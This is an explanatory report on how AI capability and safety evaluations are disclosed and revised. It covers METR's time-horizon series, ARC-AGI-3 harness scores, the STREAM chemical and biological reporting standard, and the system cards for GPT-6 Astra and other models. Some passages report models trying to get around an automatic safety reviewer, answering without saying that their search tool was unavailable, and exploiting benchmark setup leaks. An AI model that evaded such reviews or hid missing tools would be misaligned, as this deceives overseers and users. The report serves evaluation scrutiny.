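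Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. A reader who compared GPT-5's 2025 figure from the old suite, 138 minutes, with Opus 4.5's figure from the new suite, 320 minutes, would conclude that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks 2.3 times as long, a larger gap than on either suite.

The change also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth per year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR attributed the difference to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

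METR used its new method to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in its old series, which lets readers convert between old and new estimates. It left out the other 19 because some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the test software, and some had been far behind the leading models when they came out. British pollsters, by comparison, must declare a change of method but don't have to repeat an old poll with the new one.

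METR also tested the effect of the new software separately. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, and o3 had 94 and 78. On the new tasks, o3 had 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR concluded that most of the January changes came from the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and only a small part from the software. However, two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly higher with Vivaria.

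Even METR did not update every figure. In August 2026, the question-and-answer section of its website still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, essentially the old result.

### The correction of March 2026

METR chose to make the January change, but its March change corrected a mistake. Its software was meant to find the curve that best matched a model's results, but it had also been penalising steep slopes. This is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to avoid fitting a curve to noise. METR later judged that it had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero.

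The penalty made every curve too shallow. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.9 and the curve still goes through the same point, the horizon becomes 9.3 hours. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so few are long enough to correct the error. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak models.

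The change log for 3 March mentions the correction in one sentence, without giving its size or direction. METR gave both on 20 March, in a post with the formula and a comparison for every model. Without that post, a reader could easily have mistaken progress for decline. For example, if the correction cut one model's horizon from 10 hours to 8, and a better model then scored 9, a reader who remembered the 10 might think the new model was worse.

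METR did not say who found the mistake. Its data and analysis code are public, so an outsider could have found it, but the episode isn't evidence that one did.

The discovery prompted METR to look for other weaknesses. METR focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was then the longest and therefore the most sensitive to the method.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
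| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Estimated correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

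Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the most important ones. The result for private tasks might otherwise suggest that the public ones were in its training data. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR took this to illustrate how much a few tasks can matter.

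Most of the reasonable alternative analyses lowered the time horizons of recent models but kept them within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considered task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any analytical choice.

### What outsiders did with METR's data

METR's openness has allowed outsiders to criticise the series in detail. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the old suite had just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay during 2025. With so few tasks in that range, a developer could have raised its model's measured horizon a lot by training it on similar ones. The critic took this count from METR's published task data and gave METR credit for it.

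Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption in METR's curve that each tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty. When he instead estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, it hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His estimates were also better at predicting results he had held back from the analysis.

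METR measures a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts, so if two people finish a task in four hours and three others give up, the task still counts as four hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from November, found that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. By contrast, METR's own checks had mostly pointed to lower figures for the best models.

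The trend was much more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks alike changes every model's horizon by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But an error that gets larger as tasks get longer could also distort the growth rate, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its most capable people. The public data were not enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for more.

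In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described January's 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated them and considered none useful.

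These additions address the shortage of long tasks, but they introduce a new adjustment. Software could check answers to the older tasks against clear criteria. When researchers rate the answers, the score also depends on who the researchers are and what they find useful.

Newsroom America also confused the old and new trends, although METR had published all of these figures with the dates they cover. It reported that METR's original plot had shown task lengths doubling every four months. That plot, from March 2025, showed them doubling every seven months. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

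### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. To set the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Like METR's human times, the baseline excludes people who failed.

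ARC-AGI-3 scores below 100% are not necessarily subhuman, although ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human baseline, but its estimate is plausible, since many people would need more actions than the median or would fail to finish.

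ARC Prize had rescored the test soon after launching it. In the March 2026 version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, at 0.37%. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The difference is tiny compared with later gains, but anyone relying on the March version would misidentify the top-scoring model.

The dispute over the harness was more serious. ARC Prize used a plain harness so that every company's models would face the same conditions. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, as its own products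 do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

This is a good example of disclosure letting an outsider find a weakness, even though the outsider was the company with the low score. OpenAI could examine the harness and build on ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's failures. But the two organisations disagreed about whether the plain harness was wrong. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

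When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
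| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, are the best scores for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Effort made hardly any difference with the adapter, and Astra with no reasoning beat the Standard harness's best score by 34 points. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

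ARC Prize treats the scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. A customer who will use those features has good reason to care more about the adapter score, but that score is a poor basis for ranking Astra against rivals unless they get similar help. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% before Nvidia built a harness that enabled it to clear every level.

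### How the two scores were reported

TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but that the published post gave 99.99%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort, and the second is slightly above the 99.9% it recorded at high effort. Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such late changes were routine, but suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. British pollsters already have a similar duty.

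The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. When both used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold increase rather than nearly thirteenfold. The original comparison therefore exaggerated Astra's progress, though the gain was still very large. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the harness.

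Other journalists reported the scores correctly on the first day. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower score in the headline and explained the higher one in the opening paragraph. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* led with 99.9% but also gave 62.7%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an article about how much the harness matters, listed 99.9% among Astra's results without the 62.7%.

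Reporters also disagreed about who could use the adapter. Live Science wrote that rival developers could not, while TNW wrote that it relied on documented features available to any developer. Both may be partly right, because anyone building on OpenAI's models can switch these features on, but that doesn't help a company test its own model.

On the day of the launch, ARC Prize published everything a reporter needed to avoid the false comparison. But it could not control which number people repeated, and the company with the most to gain had chosen the higher one. ARC Prize's own people were not entirely consistent. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, gave the Standard score as 66% in a post.

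ARC Prize has since promised to report both results for future models and to label each with its harness. Its public *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the difference. Reporting both keeps the Standard series comparable from one model to the next, which would not have been possible if ARC Prize had simply switched to the adapter. It doesn't settle how good Astra is at unfamiliar games, because that depends on how much memory a fair test should allow.

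## The STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

METR and ARC Prize each decide what to publish about their methods, as do AI developers in their safety reports. STREAM, published in August 2025, is an attempt to give developers a common list of what to report about tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the list, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

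The standard is voluntary and applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover trials with human volunteers or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also covers only the reporting, so a developer that runs a poor test and describes it fully has complied, as under the polling rules. All the required information has to be in the safety report itself. Human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test do not count.

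### The 28 criteria

Each criterion sets minimum requirements and lists further details. A report earns half a point for meeting all the minimum requirements, or one point if it also includes all or most of the further details. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
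| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model faced | For a shortened test, the original length and how the developer chose the questions |
| Elicitation | 3 | The prompting, tools and harness | Resource limits, settings, how the developer designed the prompts, and any data used for extra training |
| Results | 3 | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
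| Baseline | 5 | How many human experts took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

The scoring can be harsh. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets no credit for that criterion, because details needed only for full credit don't make up for a missing minimum requirement.

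The criteria on threats require a developer to name the kind of attacker it has in mind, explain how the test relates to that attacker, and explain what a score could prove, which depends on how hard the test is. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score doesn't show that a model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

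Six of the nine criteria on construction and scoring concern open-ended answers, three for human graders and three for automated ones. The developer must report human graders' qualifications, how closely they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from the model. For automated graders, it must name the grading model and state whether anyone checked its marks against those of experts, because such graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them higher.

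On elicitation, a developer must state which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active. Testing a version without safeguards can understate the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable. They recommend testing both versions.

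The criteria on interpretation have no real counterpart in polling. Developers must report what they concluded and did, whether anyone involved disagreed, and how much better the model might perform within three to six months as users find new ways to prompt it. They must also state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. McCaslin and colleagues say a report must meet every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently.

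### Variables, targets and method changes in STREAM

STREAM covers adjustment variables well. In the invented test of breaking into a company network, a developer would have to disclose the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. It would also have to report results under other major test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it had not tried any. STREAM is weaker on the crashed runs, because no criterion deals specifically with runs that the developer left out. A general duty to flag scoring details that could affect the result probably covers them, but it is required only for full credit, and a reader can't tell when a developer has ignored it.

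STREAM is stricter about targets than the rules for pollsters are. A developer has to give its reference score, say where the score came from, and state whether it fixed the interpretation before seeing the result. For full credit on its overall conclusion, it must also say whether it pre-registered that interpretation, in public or with a credible third party. The inquiry into the 2015 polls recommended something similar, but the British Polling Council has not adopted it.

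Method changes are the least covered of the three. A developer that alters someone else's test must acknowledge and justify the change, and must describe any difference between the version it tested and the version it released. But none of the 28 criteria requires it to disclose how its methods have changed since its own last report.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 45% for one model, allowing a single attempt per question. A year later it reports 65% for the next model, counting the best of five attempts. Both reports could earn full marks under STREAM without warning readers that the scores are not comparable. A reader who compared the two would notice the different rules but could not work out how much of the 20-point rise came from them. The British rule on method changes would have required a warning.

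### Three safety reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. Only one person did the initial marking of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. The companies' safety teams could object before the results were final.

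| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The developers tended to omit different things. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, they found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied and eight were fully satisfied. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying what its rivals already publish. For example, only Google gave confidence intervals for one virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two developers gave.

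No report even partly satisfied any of the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgement. One of its tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult.

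The o3 report shows how much the form of a question can affect test results. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments, and asked for the single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version was probably too easy to show the difference between them.

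SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have declared this as a departure from it. But OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, which let Reed and colleagues find a likely reason for the tie. Showing which model was better required new runs by an organisation that had the questions, because disclosure alone was not enough.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these scores are best read as a starting point. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, and they accept that reasonable people could mark some criteria differently. They chose detailed reports from companies that had promised to test for these risks, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this. The three models are now well behind those in the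 safety reports of September 2026.

### Who the experts were

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. The virology comparison favored the model, however, because it took an easier version of the test than the humans did.

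A developer can also report a human score without explaining who took the test. Suppose a safety report states that a model scored 60% on a virology test and "matched experts". The experts were ten people with biology doctorates. The five virologists averaged 75% and the five from other fields averaged 45%, so the group's average was 60%.

| Experts in the baseline | Average score | What the developer could claim |
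|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | The model matches experts |
| The five virologists | 75% | The model falls well short of experts |
| The five other biologists | 45% | The model far exceeds experts |

The model's score is the same in every row. If the worry is that an amateur could use the model in place of a virologist, the second row is the relevant one, and the published claim is too alarming. If the developer had recruited only the other five, the claim would have been even more alarming.

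To meet STREAM's minimum for this criterion, a developer must report the number of experts, their fields, and their education or experience. Those details would be enough to show a reader that half of this group were not virologists. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it found the experts and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as recruiting them all from one laboratory.

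A baseline from ten people is also imprecise. If scores within each half of the group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average of 60% runs from about 47% to 73%. A report must give this interval to get full credit on a separate criterion. Another criterion covers how much time the experts had, what tools they could use, and how the developer motivated them. If the experts rushed through the test for a flat fee, the baseline would be too low and the model would look more dangerous than it is.

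Human baselines are becoming less useful, because once models outscore experts, a higher score no longer brings them closer to a meaningful threshold. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and found that the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. STREAM allows developers to omit the human comparison when weaker models already far outperform people, provided that they justify another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the previous one, though easy, can hide a steady rise to a dangerous level. A panel of experts could instead agree in advance on which scores would be worrying.

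### Gaps in the wider record

Several broader studies suggest that these omissions also occur outside biology. The largest, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel et al., June 2026), combined public data on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the same paper). The limit on the length of the model's answer was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, was missing for 93.9%. These are the two most basic settings needed to repeat a test. For tests in which a model carries out a task in several steps, the evaluation plan and resource limits were always missing.

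Readers need to know what a test measures more than they need its temperature setting, which may not matter much because they could often guess it and get a similar score. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 items that should accompany a benchmark, including its purpose, scoring method and known limitations (the list is unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria). The median benchmark included 10.7% of these items. All the benchmarks included a score, but none linked to a pre-registered plan.

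Some of these details may be in documents that Reuel and colleagues' software missed, but a manual search can also fail to find them. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a short summary form and tried to complete it for three models using public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single average safety score across six datasets, so they could not tell whether the model did badly on, say, toxic language. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found no safety results. Google's announcement mentioned an internal safety review but did not disclose its findings.

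Reports give the least information about who did the testing and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports by developers and outside testers on leading models. They scored each from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account).

| What the report explains | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
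| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and this tended to be about the people who supplied human baselines rather than the testers. STREAM requires details of the question-writers, the graders and the human experts, but it would not fill this gap because it has no criterion on what an outside tester was paid or whether the developer could block its findings.

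These studies count what developers and testers disclose, but they don't check whether better-documented results are more accurate. Staufer and colleagues scored only thoroughness and did not judge how well anyone had run the tests. Dhar and colleagues say their form's usefulness still needs empirical validation. McCaslin and colleagues cite reporting rules in medicine and machine learning as precedents, which make their case plausible but are not evidence about AI safety tests.

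An independent group could measure the standard's effect by rerunning tests that the same developers had reported before and after adopting it, and comparing how far off the original figures were. This would show whether the scores can be reproduced, but not whether they are correct, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Dangerous knowledge and leaked questions

The main objection to detailed reporting is that publishing the details of a test can do harm. A question about how to make a virus more transmissible, published with a good answer, is advice on making a weapon. Publishing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards carries a similar risk. Even a report that contains no instructions can draw attention to a method or pathogen that few people had considered.

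Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen the answers will score well without having the skill, so disclosure would make future results less accurate. Developers may then overestimate the danger or be unable to compare a new model with an old one.

Both risks are real, but they apply to only a few of STREAM's criteria. Disclosing the number of questions in a test, the graders' qualifications or a confidence interval would not help anyone build a weapon. Secrecy can't explain the missing human scores in the Gemini report, since Reed and colleagues took them from published papers. Danger better explains the missing sample questions and elicitation details, though commercial secrecy could also explain the missing elicitation details.

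Developers can publish their method while withholding the test questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest printing one sample question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps redacted, which still shows readers roughly how hard the test is. Publishing only one question also gives future models very little to memorise.

In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio describes further precautions against leaks. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. If a model scored 80% on shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, leaked answers would be an obvious possible explanation. SecureBio also adds "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that make leaked tasks easier to find. It gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train their models to do better on particular tasks.

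Keeping a test private makes it safer from leaks, but its mistakes are likely to last longer because outsiders can't find faulty questions that they aren't allowed to see. Faulty questions are common enough that METR revised or removed dozens of tasks in January 2026. OpenAI was able to challenge ARC Prize's harness because ARC Prize had made it public.

Developers can also disclose the sensitive details privately. Under STREAM, a developer can leave them out of its report and still earn full credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. The European code of practice similarly relies on confidential reports to a regulator. Private review can be more thorough than publication allows, because the reviewer can see the questions and prompts.

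The public then has to trust the reviewer, but Staufer and colleagues found the least information on this point. A reviewer that depends on the developer for access or money may be reluctant to criticise it. Under its rules, SecureBio discloses any funding and refuses payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of the method.

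A cryptographic commitment lets a developer later prove that it has not changed a plan or a set of questions, without publishing either beforehand. The developer puts the questions, the scoring rule and the pass mark in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. It publishes the code before testing starts. Afterwards it shows the file to a reviewer, who runs the same function and checks that the codes match. Changing one character of the file would produce a different code. The random string stops outsiders from working out the file's contents by testing guesses against the published code.

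This would suit STREAM's criterion on pre-registration, especially where the pass mark is sensitive. It would not show that the test questions were good. A developer could also publish codes for ten plans and later reveal only the one that produced the result it wanted. To prevent that, developers would have to lodge every commitment in a public register and account for each one after the tests.

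## The safety reports on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

The inquiry into the 2015 British polls began by recalculating each firm's published figures. To do the same with a safety report, a reader needs to know the model version, safeguards, harness, attempts, grader and pass mark behind each score. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on 3 September and revised on three later dates that month, gives enough detail for this on some tests but not on others.

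Between July and 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Of the changes at Anthropic, this one most needs explaining. The cards that record it came out before Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show how Anthropic tested or rated that model.

### Three results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table shows what OpenAI's written account includes for one test from each area.

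| | Virology troubleshooting | ExploitBench | Research debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Diagnose failed laboratory experiments | Turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks | Fix real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments |
| Number of tasks | 322 | 41 | 41 |
| Astra's score | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct | 100% | 78% |
| Safeguards | Model trained to refuse some requests | Not stated | Not stated |
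| Harness | Not stated | Lists the files and tools supplied | Not stated |
| Attempts | One per question | Five, with the results combined | Not stated |
| Excluded runs | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Grader | Answer key, no partial credit | 16 checks for each flaw | Not stated |
| Pass mark | 31% | None | Exists, but not stated |
| Source of pass mark | Scores of 36 virologists | None | Not stated |

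The virology test is the best documented. A model has to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. SecureBio recommends this format, and OpenAI had used an easier one for o3. The pass mark comes from SecureBio's paper, in which a virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this score to 31% and treats it as the 80th percentile.

Astra's exact score was 55.78%, which is 179.6 questions out of 322. The test gives no partial credit, so a single run would produce a whole number of correct answers. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, but it doesn't say how many.

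The treatment of refusals matters more. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if Astra could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts refusals as correct, as an upper limit on how many questions Astra could answer. It does this for all four tests it uses for the High threshold in biology, which concerns helping novices make known threats.

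| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | With refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four tests, or two without the adjustment. The result changed on the test of hands-on knowledge, where Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and the adjustment counted 16 refusals as correct. Excluding those 16 questions would give 38 of 44, or 86%, so Astra passes whether refusals are excluded or counted as correct. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to its safety training rather than to new capability.

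The pass marks vary in quality. The 54% comes from 19 scientists and the 36.4% from 12, so the lower mark depends on roughly the third-best person in the group. The four tests for the higher Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts designing new threats, are even less well founded. OpenAI set the marks for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. It doesn't give the experts' answers or say whether it fixed the marks before seeing Astra's scores, which STREAM asks for. Astra fell well short on these three tests, so moderately different marks would not have changed the result.

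ExploitBench combines five attempts at each flaw, and a single attempt that takes full control of the program earns full marks. OpenAI thinks Astra's 100% score may be inflated because the flaws are old enough to have been in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that. OpenAI also built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 31.5% on it. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since the newer test seems to give credit only for complete attacks.

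No test score put Astra over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines in words. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* had announced only that the company could not rule this out. The card describes Astra attacking a browser and an operating-system kernel while experts supervised but gave no advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Whether successes like these are enough to meet the "many" systems requirement is a matter of judgement.

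On research debugging, Astra fixed 32 of 41 bugs, which OpenAI reports was below its threshold for High capability. The threshold must therefore be between 33 and 41, so Astra may have missed it by anywhere from one to nine bugs. In an appendix added on 22 September, OpenAI describes the same result as below the Critical threshold. One of the two labels is probably a mistake, but High and Critical refer to different levels of danger.

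### What OpenAI changed after GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. Only the cybersecurity rating was different for Astra. But OpenAI also changed many of the tests between the two models, and it announced all the changes in this table.

| Change | Reason given | What a reader still lacks |
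|---|---|---|
| Retired two biological design tests and added three | The old tests had faults, and the new ones use unpublished laboratory data | The expert answers behind the new pass marks |
| Retired three cyber tests | Two had become too easy, and better tests had replaced the third | Astra's scores on the retired tests |
| Added SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench and the ExploitBench set of newer flaws | Fresh or private material that Astra is less likely to have seen, and signs of where to strengthen internal software | Any pass mark |
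| Changed the scoring and software for ExploitBench | A closer match to the public leaderboard | The size of the increase, which OpenAI calls slight |
| Replaced the grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws | The old grader misjudged which flaw an attack had used | Astra's score with the old grader |
| Tracked 11 kinds of misaligned behaviour, up from 6 | More complete coverage | The effect on the number of cases |
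| Updated five alignment tests on 22 September | None | What was different |
| Corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September | A "misconfiguration" | The old scores and the nature of the mistake |

The retired biology tests are the best example of a change that readers can learn from. In one, models had to pick the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five. OpenAI did not tell them that only one protein in each set was right, but some intermediate versions of the model worked it out from a software setting with "single_true" in its name. If a model had to choose exactly the right proteins, random guessing among the 31 possible selections would score about 3%. A model that knew there was only one would score 20% by guessing, against an old pass mark of 30%. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, so the leak had not pushed either over the mark, but it would have made any later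 rise hard to interpret.

OpenAI ran the updated alignment tests on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the original results in the main text, so readers can compare the two models on either version, much as METR's retesting lets them compare old and new time horizons. The updates raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer from 5% to 7.3%. Astra made no such attempts on either version.

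OpenAI described the updates as slight, but the results of one test changed much more. The test measures how often a model answers without mentioning that its search tool is unavailable. In the original results, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 10 times as often as Astra. An appendix of 29 September gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. Astra is clearly better in both sets of results, but readers have no explanation for the difference between the ratios.

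Most comparisons in the Astra card are with "GPT-5.6 Sol", but a reader needs another card to learn that this name covers two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card dated 6 August, introduced a new version of Sol for ChatGPT while the July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions, but for any one test a reader can't tell which version Astra beat.

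### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has given its rating in slightly different words, and for slightly different risks, since the start of 2026.

| Date | Model | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Alignment | Low |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Alignment | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
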